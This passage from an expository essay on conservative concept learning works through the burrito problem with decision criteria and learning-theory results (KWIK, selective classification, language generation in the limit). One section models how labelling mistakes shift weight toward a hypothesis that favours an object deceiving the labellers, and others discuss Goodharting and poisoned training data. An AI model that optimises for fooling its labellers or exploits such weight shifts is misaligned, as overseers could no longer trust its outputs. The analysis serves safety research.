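| Item A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.872 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Item B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.850 | 3 | 0.85 |

The maximum-probability criterion selects A and the other two select B. Yudkowsky suspected that fitting all the hypotheses well might not be the same as maximising the mixture, and this example shows such a difference. But the overlap result depends on the level t. At t = 0.9, two hypotheses accept A and none accept B, so the overlap criterion also selects A.

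If the weights are right and the system makes one item, A has an 87.2% chance of being good and B has 85%, so someone who cares only about that chance should take A. If the system makes 1,000 items of the same kind, about 150 turn out bad with B whichever hypothesis is right, while A has an 80% chance of producing about 10 bad ones and a 20% chance of producing about 600. A still has the lower average, 128 against 150, but anyone who couldn't cope with 600 bad burritos would have reason to choose B.

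Another reason to choose B is distrust of the weights. *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) defends maximising the average with the example of a robot that has to choose between two squares without knowing which one its users want it to occupy. If each candidate goal is equally likely to be the one with more weight, someone who held either goal would agree in advance that the robot should go to the more probable square and stay there, even though this looks unfair to the other goal. The essay then lists cases in which they would not agree. An important one is when the learner systematically gives the intended goal too little weight. Learners often penalise complexity, and what people want tends to be more complicated than the proxies for it. In the burrito problem, "and not poisonous" makes the rule longer, so a hypothesis that includes it starts with less weight.

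A defender of averaging can reply that the weights should be corrected. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* argues that anyone with a reason to expect a conservative method to work can include that reason in the mixture and trade it off against other gains. Here a small correction would be enough, because the maximum-probability criterion also selects B once hypothesis 3 has more than 23.7% of the weight (0.14 ÷ 0.59). This reply seems right when the builders know which hypothesis the learner has given too little weight. If they only know that it has probably underweighted some hypothesis, they can't tell which weight to raise, and a criterion that protects every plausible hypothesis has an advantage.

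### Between the average and the worst case

Some criteria fall between the average and the worst case. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) consider a robot that learns from demonstrations but is unsure what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. They think planning for the worst possibility makes robots too timid. A robot might avoid an unfamiliar red patch of floor because it could be lava, and a self-driving car might never merge onto a busy highway. Their method balances average performance against conditional value at risk, which is the average performance over the worst part of the distribution.

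For item A, the worst 20% of the weight belongs to hypothesis 3, so the average over it is 0.40. Over the worst half it is

(0.2 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.99) ÷ 0.5 = 0.754

and over everything it is 0.872, the mixture probability. B scores 0.85 however much of the distribution one looks at. A comes out ahead only when the average covers more than about 84% of the weight. Brown and colleagues give the worst tenth or less as typical for applications where risk matters, and that would select B.

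They chose this quantity over a simple quantile partly because a quantile can stay the same even when one outcome is disastrous. The score that A reaches with 80% probability is 0.99, and it would still be 0.99 if hypothesis 3 gave A a score of zero. The weighted form of overlap has the same problem, because it adds up the weight of the hypotheses above the level t (0.8 for A and 1.0 for B) without measuring how far below t the others fall. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, a 1963 paper in operations research, already treated the highest expected value and the highest probability as separate objectives.

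*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) presents a method for models that score steps of reasoning. The method moves from the average towards the worst case by changing the weights for each item. It starts with weights based on how well each hypothesis explains the training data, multiplies each by e^(−pᵢ(x)/β), and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives hypotheses with low scores more influence. With β = 1, hypothesis 3's weight for item A rises from 0.20 to 0.31 and A's score drops to 0.807, so B, which stays at 0.85, ranks first. The score approaches the mixture probability as β grows, and the lowest score from any hypothesis with nonzero weight as β approaches zero.

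### An object that deceives the labeller

Yudkowsky's weird object, the one that makes people certain they are looking at a burrito, is a more extreme case of item A. Suppose the learner has two hypotheses, "whatever the labellers would call a burrito" and the intended rule. The deceptive object scores 1 under the labeller hypothesis and 0 under the intended rule. An ordinary burrito scores 0.97 and 0.98. If the labeller hypothesis has weight v, the deceptive object has the higher mixture probability when

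v > 0.97v + 0.98(1 − v)

which works out at v > 0.9703. The intended rule therefore protects the user as long as it keeps about 3% of the weight. That sounds easy, but mistaken labels can use up the margin quickly. Suppose the intended rule starts with 90% of the weight and allows a 2% chance that the labeller slips, while the labeller hypothesis predicts every label with a probability of 98%, mistakes included. Correct labels don't change the balance, since both hypotheses give them 98%. Each mistake multiplies the odds in favour of the labeller hypothesis by 0.98 ÷ 0.02 = 49. The odds start at 1 to 9. After one mistake the labeller hypothesis has 84.5% of the weight, and after two it has 99.6%, which is enough for the deceptive object to win.

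Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem using two theories, one about harm and one about recorded harm. As long as the recording works, more data doesn't change the ratio of the two theories' probabilities. When the recording first fails, the evidence shifts towards the theory about recorded harm.

The worst-case criterion scores the deceptive object 0 and the burrito 0.97, provided that the intended rule is still on the list. After two mistakes, the intended rule has 0.37% of the weight. A cutoff of 0.1% keeps the rule, so the burrito wins, but a cutoff of 1% removes it, and the deceptive object wins by 1 to 0.97. With a 1% cutoff, the overlap criterion can't choose between the two objects because the only remaining hypothesis accepts both. The worst-case criterion gives more protection than averaging here only if its cutoff is below about 3%. With a 5% cutoff it does worse. If the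 intended rule has 4% of the weight, averaging still selects the burrito (0.970 to 0.960), but the worst-case criterion discards the rule and selects the deceptive object.

### Choosing a cutoff and counting rules

If the cutoff is too low, "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" stays on the list and gives every new number a worst case of 0. The number 7 then ties with 28, which the teacher has explicitly ruled out. The results for other cutoffs are as follows:

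| Cutoff | Rules that remain | New numbers with the best worst case |
|---|---|---|
| none | all four | all tie at 0 |
| 5% | three | 7, 11, 17 |
| 20% | two | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
| 30% | one | every new odd number |

The criterion goes from accepting nothing to accepting 9⁹⁹⁹ as the cutoff rises from zero to 30%. The weights never change, so how cautious the criterion is depends only on the cutoff, which the designer has to choose.

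A fixed cutoff can also leave the list empty. If 1,000 rules are equally credible, each has 0.1% of the weight, and a cutoff of 1% removes them all. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by ranking the hypotheses from most to least credible and keeping each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. For the four number rules, these fractions are 100%, 29%, 14% and 1%, so an α of 5% keeps the first three. The top hypothesis is always kept, and a theorem limits the chance of ever dropping the true one if α is small enough. With 1,000 equally credible rules and an α of 1%, the first 100 are kept, though which 100 depends on how the system breaks ties.

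The results of both kinds of cutoff can change with how the list of rules is written. For example, "primes from 3 to 19", which has 14% of the weight, could be split into two versions with 7% each that differ only over numbers nobody will ask about. A 10% cutoff keeps the original rule but removes both versions, which raises the worst case for 9 from 0 to 1. The mixture probabilities stay the same because the weights of the two versions add up to the original 14%.

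Counting rules without weights is even more sensitive to the list. Murphy takes the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 as examples of an unknown category and considers three rules that fit: powers of two, even numbers and all numbers below 100. If each rule has one vote, 88 gets two out of three and an odd number such as 33 gets one. Murphy points out that further examples of powers of two would never change these figures, since a rule either fits or it doesn't. (The usual cure is to favour smaller categories, which make the examples less of a coincidence.)

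The third idea can be described more finely by listing each interval separately. Tenenbaum's model of how people play this game includes all 5,050 intervals of whole numbers between 1 and 100, along with 40 mathematical rules. An interval fits the four examples if it starts at 1 or 2 and ends anywhere from 64 to 100, so 2 × 37 = 74 intervals fit. All of them contain 33, but only 26 contain 88. If these 74 intervals, "powers of two" and "even numbers" each get one vote, 33 gets 74 votes out of 76 and 88 gets 27. The longer list reverses the order of 33 and 88 without adding any information about the category.

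Weighting the hypotheses prevents this. In the simplest version that Murphy describes, the mathematical rules share two thirds of the initial probability and the intervals share one third. Each mathematical rule then starts with about 250 times the probability of each interval, and adding more intervals would only divide their third into smaller pieces. Someone still has to choose the two-thirds share, which Tenenbaum set by hand. An overlap criterion that counts every hypothesis equally leaves that decision to whoever writes the list of hypotheses.

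### When the criteria agree

In the easiest case, one item scores at least as high as every other item under every hypothesis. No other item can rank above it on any criterion, whatever the weights, level or cutoff. "Definitely a burrito" would describe such an item, if one exists.

For yes-or-no rules, a slightly weaker condition is enough for the average and the worst case to agree. Suppose some item satisfies every plausible rule, and the rules below the cutoff have less total weight than the lightest plausible rule. Then the item with the highest mixture probability must also satisfy every plausible rule, because failing even one would lower its probability by more than all the discarded rules together could raise it. The number rules meet this condition with a cutoff of 5%, since the discarded rule has 1% and the lightest remaining one has 14%.

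Graded rules rarely give an item a perfect score, but something similar holds if one item comes close. Let ε be a small number, and suppose some familiar item scores at least 1 − ε under every hypothesis. The winner x has to match that average, so M(x) ≥ 1 − ε. If hypothesis i rates x poorly, the average can be at most 1 − wᵢ(1 − pᵢ(x)), even with perfect scores from all the others. Putting the two together gives

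pᵢ(x) ≥ 1 − ε / wᵢ

In the table of items A and B, B scores 0.85 under every hypothesis, so ε is 0.15. The item with the highest average must then score at least 0.25 under a hypothesis with 20% of the weight. A scores 0.40 under that hypothesis, which clears this minimum. If B had scored 0.98 throughout, the minimum would have been 0.90 and A would have lost. Averaging therefore guarantees a high score under every hypothesis whose weight is much larger than ε, but it guarantees nothing under a hypothesis whose weight is ε or less.

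*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* responds to the researcher Stuart Armstrong's claim that uncertainty about goals can defeat Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it. Its initial analysis is more pessimistic. The true goal needs more than half the weight to be sure of any consideration, because the system might find something that satisfies all the other goals and sacrifices the true one. A commenter on the piece gives the example of a system that considers it equally likely that it should make paperclips or staples. The system has no particular reason to look for an object that serves as both, and if such an object is less efficient, it will make only one of the two.

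The figure of one half assumes that no option scores well under every goal. According to the essay, plausible goals should overlap a good deal because they had to fit the same evidence. If a burrito scores at least 0.97 under every goal, the necessary weight falls from 50% to about 3%. Using probabilities also helps because they all have the same maximum. With open-ended scores, a goal with 1% of the weight can dominate simply because its scores are on a scale a hundred times larger. *When Goodharting is optimal* proposes rescaling the scores to remove this distortion.

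These calculations assume that the list includes a hypothesis that rejects the bad item. If we remove the band rule from the freshness example, two versions of "fresher is better" remain, the steep curve and the gentle one, with half the weight each. If people actually reject anything above 7, the maximum-probability criterion still selects a freshness of 10 and gives it a 98% chance of being right. The worst-case criterion also selects 10, with a score of 0.96. Both curves accept everything from about 6.3 upwards at a level of 0.8, so the overlap criterion doesn't distinguish 7 from 10. All three criteria therefore accept 10, and nothing in their results indicates that it is wrong.

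*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) calls a requirement of this kind "semantic coverage", meaning that the system's probabilities represent the safety-relevant uncertainty about how to interpret a statement. The intended rule doesn't have to be on the list. Suppose the learner has never considered that a burrito can be too fresh, but has considered that it should hold its shape on a plate, and wet burritos stop holding their shape at a freshness of 7. If the shape rule gives the same 0.95 and 0.05 as the band rule, about 6% of the weight is enough to bring the maximum back from 10 to 7. The shape rule wouldn't guard against ricin, which doesn't affect a burrito's shape.

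## Theorems: what can be guaranteed when several rules fit the data

What the three criteria choose depends on weights, levels and cutoffs that somebody has to set. Learning theorists have proved results that need none of these numbers. They keep every rule that fits the examples, however far-fetched, assume that one of those rules is the true one, and work out what a learner can do without making mistakes. Some of their theorems are about labelling items and others are about producing new ones. A learner can sometimes produce new items safely even when it can't safely label the items people show it.

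### Answering only when every rule agrees

The version space is the set of all rules on the learner's list that label every example correctly. (The term goes back to a 1977 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell.) A learner can be cautious by answering only when all the rules in the version space agree, and abstaining otherwise. If the true rule is on the list and the labels are correct, it is in the version space, so any unanimous answer is correct, though the learner may abstain too often.

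All four number rules from the burrito discussion fit the seven labels, so all four are in the version space. They all reject every even number, including 2 and 6, so the learner can classify infinitely many unlabelled numbers as "out". But it can't classify any new number as "in", because the rule "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" rejects them all. Without that rule, it could also accept 7, 11 and 17, but it would still have to abstain on 9 and 21.

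A longer list of rules makes the learner more cautious. Suppose the list contains all 2²³ rules for the numbers from 1 to 30 that fit the labels. Half of these rules accept any given unlabelled number and half reject it, so the learner abstains on all 23. It can classify an unlabelled number only if the list leaves out some of these rules.

This policy treats rules the way the worst-case criterion does when the cutoff is zero. It uses no weights, so it avoids errors from choosing them badly. But a single mislabelled example permanently removes the true rule, whereas a learner with weights would only give that rule less weight.

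### Learning by saying "don't know"

A learner that abstains can get better if someone then tells it the answer. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, turned this into the KWIK framework that came up in the Arbital discussion. A run goes as follows:

1. The environment picks a true rule from the learner's list and keeps it secret.
2. It picks an item, and it may pick the most awkward one available.
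3. The learner either gives an answer or says "don't know".
4. After a "don't know", the learner sees the correct answer. If it gave an answer, it sees nothing, and a wrong answer makes the whole run a failure.

The learner's performance is measured by the maximum number of times it might say "don't know". For a finite list of rules, the learner keeps the version space up to date. When the remaining rules disagree about an item, it says "don't know", sees the correct answer and removes every rule that predicted something else. At least one of the disagreeing rules must be wrong, so each "don't know" removes at least one rule. The true rule is never removed, so a learner that starts with N rules can say "don't know" at most N − 1 times.

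With the four number rules, the learner says "don't know" at most three times. If the teacher means "primes from 3 to 19" and the learner sees 21, 9 and 7 in that order, the learner removes "all odd numbers", then "odd numbers from 3 to 19", then "only 3, 5, 13 and 19". If the learner sees 9 first, the answer removes two rules, and the learner needs to say "don't know" only twice.

Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner knows this but not who the two people are. With ten regulars there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who memorised what happened with each group might have to say "don't know" about all of them. But there are only 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so an owner who rules out pairs instead has to say "don't know" at most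 89 times.

Another of their examples shows why a rule that fits the data may not be good enough. A road's cost is a weighted sum of three known features, but a traveller doesn't know the weights. The traveller takes the middle of three routes and finds that a road with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with [1, 0, 0] costs 1. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit both observations. They imply a cost of 14 for the top route and 13 for the middle one, so a traveller who trusts them will take the middle route forever. The true weights are 1, 2 and 0, and the top route costs 12.

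A KWIK learner can tell that a road with features [0, 1, 1] costs 2, because those features are the difference between the features of two roads it has seen, so the cost must be the difference between their costs. The top route includes a road with features [0, 0, 1], which no combination of the two gives, so the learner answers "don't know". It provisionally assumes the unknown road is free and tries it. This is a good policy when the worst outcome is a long drive, but a system that makes burritos would have to ask someone about an uncertain burrito instead of serving it to find out.

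The framework also covers rules that give probabilities, but the learner then needs many more answers. To estimate the chance that a biased coin lands heads to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of failing, it has to see

(1 / 2ε²) × ln(2 / δ)

tosses. For an accuracy of five percentage points and a 5% risk of failure, that comes to 738 "don't knows" about a single coin.

A learner that must never be wrong in either direction can have to say "don't know" extremely often. Suppose an item is acceptable only if it has all of certain features, and the learner doesn't know which of n features these are. Li and colleagues note that a learner that guesses "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, whereas a KWIK learner may need a number of "don't knows" that grows like 2^(n/2). With 40 features, that means at most 41 mistakes for the first learner and about a million "don't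 knows" for the second.

The guessing learner requires every feature that the good items so far have had in common. It therefore sometimes rejects a good item, but anything it accepts satisfies the true rule. This is enough for someone who only wants to avoid bad burritos and doesn't need the learner to recognise every good one. People still have to tell the learner when it has rejected something good.

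### Unanimous answers about geography

A learner can't check an infinite list of rules one at a time. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) shows that in one setting, checking two rules is enough. The system in the paper translates questions about geography into the terms of a database query. It treats a question as a collection of words and assumes that each word always contributes the same terms. The training examples give the terms for a whole question but don't show which word each term came from.

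Suppose the system has seen "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa" with their translations. It can then translate "area of Ohio" without working out what any single word means:

(area of Ohio) = (cities in Ohio) − (cities in Iowa) + (area of Iowa)

Adding and subtracting the three translations in the same way gives the answer, and every mapping from words to terms that fits the examples must produce the same answer.

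Let each row of a matrix S count the words in one training question, and let the corresponding row of T count the terms in its translation. A mapping M fits the examples if SM = T, and usually infinitely many mappings do. If M may contain any real numbers, all the mappings that fit give the same translation of a new question exactly when its word counts are a linear combination of the rows of S.

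To test whether all the mappings that fit the data agree on a question, the system chooses one of them, then picks a second at random from a small region of fitting mappings around it. If any two fitting mappings disagree on the question, the mappings in the region that agree with the first choice form a slice with no thickness, like a line across a square. A random choice has probability 0 of landing on that slice. So if the two chosen mappings agree, then with probability 1 all the fitting mappings agree.

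The guarantee holds even though real numbers allow some absurd mappings, such as one in which a word contributes half a term. Extra rules can break unanimity and make the system abstain, but they can't make it give a wrong answer. A builder who isn't sure whether a rule belongs on the list can therefore safely include it, though the system may then answer less often.

Khani and colleagues tried the method on GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about the United States, using 600 for training and 280 for testing. Every answer the system gave was correct. It recovered the right terms for 70% of the test questions and the complete query for 59%, and it abstained on the others. The best system at the time answered 91.1% correctly, but without a guarantee that any particular answer was correct.

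The guarantee didn't strictly apply to GeoQuery either, because the assumption about words is false for real questions. "Largest" means longest for a river and biggest for a city, and the researchers used pairs of words to get around this. The perfect score is therefore a test result, not a consequence of the theorem. It amounts to about 165 complete queries without an error, and a run like that would not be surprising even if the true error rate were between 1% and 2%.

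They also considered training data that an adversary has altered. If the number of alterations has a known limit, the system can keep every mapping that makes at most that many errors on the data. The version space grows and the system abstains more often, but its answers stay correct. This offers some protection against a labeller's occasional mistakes, provided that someone can put a limit on their number. In another experiment, the system asked for a translation only when it couldn't already derive one, and it needed about half as many labelled examples to reach the same recall.

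### How often the learner can answer

A learner that always abstains never makes a mistake, so a guarantee of correctness is of little use unless we also know roughly how often the learner will answer. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) train a learner on m labelled items drawn at random from a fixed distribution. They define its coverage as the probability that it will give an answer for another item from the same distribution.

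For a finite list of N rules, they prove that unanimous answering has a coverage of at least

1 − O(N + ln(1/δ)) / m

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The O hides a constant factor. Doubling the number of examples halves the limit on how often the learner abstains, and no other method that is certain never to err can cover more.

Guarantees are much weaker when the list of rules is infinite. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that for linear classifiers, which separate positive from negative items with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, there is a distribution on which every error-free learner has to abstain on everything. To see how this can happen, suppose the learner has seen a thousand points on a circle, all positive. A straight line can separate any new point on the circle from all the others, and another line can leave it on their side. One consistent rule rejects the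 new point and another accepts it, so the learner has to abstain, and would still have to after a million more examples.

On less contrived data, such as items drawn from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, the same learner's abstention rate falls towards zero as the examples accumulate. To decide whether to abstain, the learner adds the new item to the examples, first as a positive and then as a negative, and checks each time whether some line still separates the two groups. If both labels are possible, it abstains. With these two checks, it doesn't have to inspect infinitely many lines.

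The guarantee of correctness holds for any item, while the guarantee about coverage holds only for items like the ones in the training data. This suits a system that searches among things nobody has ever made. The learner may have to abstain on most of what the search finds, but a unanimous "yes" is as reliable for a strange object as for an ordinary one.

The circle also shows that producing a positive item differs from classifying a given one. Any half-plane that contains three of the positive points also contains the triangle between them. A learner that can't classify a new point on the circle can therefore still name as many new positive points as anyone wants, if it can choose them from inside the triangle.

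### Producing new items without knowing the rule

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, worked out how far this advantage goes for a learner that sees only positive examples. A "language" in their sense is any infinite set of items, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the even numbers. An adversary picks one language from a possibly infinite list, L₁, L₂, L₃, and so on. It then shows the learner the members of that language one at a time, in any order, as long as every member eventually appears. The learner can check whether an item belongs to any particular language on the list, but it is not told which language the adversary chose or whether its own outputs are correct.

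After each example, the learner has to name an item it hasn't seen. It succeeds if, from some point on, every item it names belongs to the true language. This is close to the request for a sixth burrito, except that examples keep arriving and none are negative.

In 1967, Mark Gold studied the harder task of identifying the language and proved that it is impossible in general. One proof uses lists of evenly spaced numbers. Some have a smallest number and go up forever, and others go on forever in both directions. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "all whole numbers from 0 up". The learner must guess this at some point, because otherwise the adversary could continue forever and the learner would never identify that list. The adversary then shows −1 and carries on upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 up", then shows −2, and so on. If this continues forever,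 the adversary shows every whole number, positive and negative, so the correct answer is the list of all whole numbers, and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

Producing new members of the same languages is easy. Suppose the learner has seen 5 and 8. The true spacing must divide 3, so any language that contains 5 and 8 also contains 11, 14, 17 and every later number in the series. The learner can keep naming these numbers forever without knowing where the language starts or whether it has a start.

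Kleinberg and Mullainathan define the closure of the examples as the set of items that belong to every consistent language, or equivalently, the items that the whole version space accepts. After 5 and 8, the closure is 5, 8, 11, 14 and so on. A new item from the closure always belongs to the true language, because the true language is one of the consistent languages.

If the list of languages is finite, the learner can succeed using only the closure, which is the set of items shared by every language consistent with the examples. Some groups of languages on the list may have only a finite number of items in common. Let m be the largest such number. Once the learner has seen m + 1 different examples, the languages that are still consistent share more than m items, so they must share infinitely many, and the learner can always name a new item from that shared set. For example, the odd numbers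 and the set made up of 1, 3, 5 and all the even numbers share three items. If the list contains only these two languages and an adversary first shows 1, 3 and 5, the learner can't name a new item that is certain to be correct, but any different fourth example rules out one of the languages.

No such limit exists for identification, even with two languages. If they are "all whole numbers" and "even numbers", an adversary can show as many even numbers as it likes without revealing which language it has chosen. A learner that only has to produce something valid can name an even number without seeing any examples, because even numbers belong to both languages.

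### When no new item is certain

With an infinite list, the closure may contain nothing beyond the examples. Suppose the list consists of all languages made up of an evenly spaced series plus a finite set of exceptions. After any number of examples, one consistent language contains just those examples, as its exceptions, and every number above some high starting point. That starting point can be set above any new number the learner might name, so no new number is certain to be in the true language.

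This is the same obstacle as the rule "only these five burritos", which rejects every sixth burrito. Kleinberg and Mullainathan require languages to be infinite, which rules out a language that only lists the examples. But a language made of that list plus infinitely many irrelevant items is still allowed, and it also rejects every sixth burrito.

The learner can still succeed by guessing well. In this example, it can continue the series from the two largest numbers it has seen. If the true language is 5, 8, 11 and so on, plus the exception 100, a learner that has seen 5, 8, 11 and 100 continues from 11 and 100 and wrongly names 189. Once it has seen two members of the series above 100, such as 101 and 104, every number it names will be right, though it never finds out that it has reached this point.

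A learner that goes through the list in order, keeping each language until an example contradicts it, can get stuck permanently, so the general algorithm needs a better method. If the learner reaches a language that is too broad, no example will ever contradict it, because every member of the true language also belongs to the broader one. For instance, no number of good burritos will refute "a filling wrapped in a tortilla".

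Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore have the learner look for narrower languages. At step t, it considers the first t languages on the list and drops those that the examples contradict. It calls a language critical if it lies inside every consistent language that comes before it on the list. The learner takes the last critical language and names the first item in it that it hasn't seen. In the following run, the true language is the even numbers:

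| Step | Example | Language that joins the list | Last critical language | Output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | positive whole numbers | positive whole numbers | 1 | no |
| 2 | 24 | multiples of 3 | multiples of 3 | 3 | no |
| 3 | 36 | even numbers | multiples of 3 | 3 | no |
| 4 | 8 | multiples of 4 | multiples of 4 | 4 | yes |

At step 3 the true language is already available, but it isn't critical because it isn't a subset of "multiples of 3". The number 8 rules out "multiples of 3" at step 4. The learner then settles on "multiples of 4", which is the wrong language but contains only even numbers.

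The algorithm works for any list because the true language has a definite position on it. For each earlier language that doesn't contain the whole true language, the adversary eventually has to show an item that the language lacks, and the learner rules out that language. After all of these have been ruled out, the true language is critical, and any critical language further down the list is contained in it. Once the learner has also reached the true language on the list, it draws from that language or a part of it.

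If the list runs from simple rules to complicated ones, this procedure looks much like the search for a conservative concept. It considers the simplest rules first, admits more complicated ones as evidence accumulates, and prefers narrow rules to broad ones among those that fit. It also specifies exactly how to weigh simplicity against narrowness, which Arbital's definition left open. A later rule replaces an earlier one only if it lies entirely inside every rule before it that still fits.

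But this guarantee is much weaker than the one for unanimous answers. The learner makes a finite number of mistakes, but it can't determine how many are still to come. In the run above it made three in a row, so a system using it to serve burritos would have served three bad ones. With a finite list, the learner could have waited for m + 1 examples before naming anything.

Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) improved on this for infinite lists in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*. For each language, their algorithm needs a fixed number of different examples, regardless of the order in which the adversary shows them. But this number depends on the true language, which the learner doesn't know, so the learner still can't tell when it has seen enough. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a fixed number just by checking whether particular items belong to particular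 languages, even if there are only two languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method for finite lists avoids this problem because its builder supplies the number m at the start.

### The price in variety

An algorithm that keeps moving to narrower languages may end up producing only a small part of the true language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed this and left open whether a better algorithm could produce valid items from the whole language. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) showed in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that for most interesting lists of languages, no algorithm can.

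In the example of evenly spaced numbers, suppose the learner has seen every whole number from −10 up to some large number. If the true language starts at −10, naming −11 is a mistake. If it has no lowest number, a learner that never names anything below −10 leaves out infinitely many valid items. Naming larger numbers is correct in both cases, so a learner designed to avoid mistakes does that.

Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the examples are drawn at random from a distribution that covers the whole true language. They prove that if no learner can identify the languages on a list, then no generator in a broad class can eventually produce all of the unseen members of the true language and nothing else. If such a generator existed, a learner could identify the true language by comparing the generator's possible outputs with each language on the list, item by item. The class includes every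 generator for which a computer can decide whether a given item is a possible output, and so includes any program that writes text one piece at a time, as large language models do.

The result still holds if the variety requirement is relaxed to let the generator leave out any finite number of valid items, at least for generators whose set of outputs eventually stops changing. Charikar and Pabbaraju independently found a list for which even a weaker form of full coverage is impossible. If no variety is required, the probability that a suitable generator goes wrong falls exponentially with the number of examples.

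Kalavasis and colleagues show that a learner can achieve both validity and variety for any list of languages L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on if it also receives a growing supply of negative examples, which are items from outside the language. In the number example, learning that −11 is excluded resolves the ambiguity. They suggest that the feedback people give language models after the initial training may play this role. The result depends on the supply continuing, so we can conclude little from it about a fixed set of five bad burritos chosen in advance.

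How much this loss of variety matters depends on what people want. Someone who needs one more burrito can accept a generator that makes only one kind, but someone who hopes for a recipe that nobody has tried wants the part of the language that a safe generator tends to leave out. In these theorems, even a near-copy of an example counts as new.

### Combining two lists

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem covers any collection of languages that can be numbered L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. In 2025 researchers studied collections too large to number this way, such as the collection of all infinite sets of whole numbers. In *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation*, Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2025) answered Li, Raman and Tewari's question of whether, if a learner can generate from each of two such collections, some learner can generate from the two combined.

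It can be impossible to generate valid examples for the union of two collections of languages, even when each collection is trivial on its own. In one such pair, every language in the first collection contains all but finitely many negative integers and leaves out infinitely many positive ones. The second collection swaps positive and negative. For the first collection alone, the learner can name −1, −2, −3 and so on. Once it has passed the last missing negative integer, every number it names is in the language.

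A learner that doesn't know which collection the language comes from can't succeed. The adversary shows negative numbers in order until the learner names a new negative number. It then shows positive numbers, starting above everything the learner has named, until the learner names a new positive number, and then it goes back to the negative ones. If the learner at some point never names a new number on the side being shown, the adversary stays on that side forever, which produces a language in which the learner's outputs are wrong from then on. Otherwise, the adversary keeps switching and shows all the negative numbers and infinitely many positive ones. Each time it returns to the positive side, it skips the numbers the learner has named there, so the learner makes infinitely many mistakes.

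Labelling doesn't have this problem. Li and colleagues combine several KWIK learners by running them side by side. The combined learner outputs "don't know" whenever any of them does or two of them disagree. Each disagreement eliminates at least one learner, so combining k learners adds at most k − 1 "don't knows" to their own.

The result about generation has limited practical importance because it applies only when at least one of the two collections is too large to put in a numbered list. Rules that can be written as text or computer programs can always be listed this way. Two such lists can be combined into one, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm works on the combined list. Hanneke and colleagues show that no general method can merge two working generators using only the fact that each one works.

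### When the true rule isn't on the list

Every guarantee so far assumes that the true rule is among the learner's hypotheses. Li and colleagues include this in their definition, Khani and colleagues assume that their family of mappings contains the true one, and El-Yaniv and Wiener assume that the class contains a perfect rule. In the generation theorems, the adversary has to choose a language from the list.

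If the assumption fails, a unanimous answer can be wrong, and the learner gets no warning. If every rule ignores poison, for example, they will all classify a burrito containing ricin as acceptable. A KWIK learner with yes-or-no rules will never discover the mistake by itself, because it sees a correct label only after its rules disagree. At least one rule then matches the label, so the version space never becomes empty. People could expose the problem by also checking some of the unanimous answers.

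Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, say that a major limitation of the KWIK framework is that it covers only learners that can represent their environment exactly. Results that drop this assumption are usually called "agnostic".

A weaker guarantee holds even if no rule on the list is exactly right. Suppose the rules predict probabilities and at least one rule is never wrong by more than D. The learner removes a rule when its prediction turns out to be more than D from the correct value, so the nearly correct rule always stays. If the highest and lowest remaining predictions for an item are more than 2D apart, they can't both be within D of the correct value. The learner then says "don't know", is told the correct value, and removes at least one of the two rules. Otherwise the learner answers with the midpoint, which is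 within D of the nearly correct rule's prediction and so within 2D of the correct value.

The limit of N − 1 "don't knows" therefore still holds, but the learner's probabilities can be wrong by up to 2D. With D = 0.05, they are within 0.10 of the correct ones. However, someone has to know D, and it has to hold for every item the learner might meet. If the best rule on the list gives a ricin burrito a probability of 0.98 and the correct value is 0, then D is at least 0.98, and an error of up to 2D allows any answer.

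For random examples, *Agnostic Selective Classification*, by El-Yaniv and Wiener, compares the learner with the best rule on its list. Under certain conditions on the learning problem, a learner that may abstain can perform as well as that rule, and the share of items on which it abstains shrinks as examples accumulate. The exact method is hard to compute because it requires finding the rule with the fewest errors on the data. The best rule on the list may also be bad. If it approves burritos containing ricin, a learner that matches it will approve them too.

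## Experiments on people and animals: how far examples are extended

A learner that only eliminates rules learns nothing from an example that fits every remaining rule. The examples 12, 28 and 44 fit both "multiples of four" and "all even numbers", so it would keep both rules. Most people would guess multiples of four, because someone who meant all even numbers would probably have included one that isn't a multiple of four, such as 10. Psychologists have measured how strongly people draw such conclusions, and their results matter for the burrito problem because the intended rule is whatever a person meant by the examples.

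### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum asked eight people to imagine a computer program that accepts some whole numbers under 100 and rejects the rest. He showed them either one or four numbers, told them these were random examples of what the program accepts, and had them rate how likely the program was to accept each of 30 test numbers.

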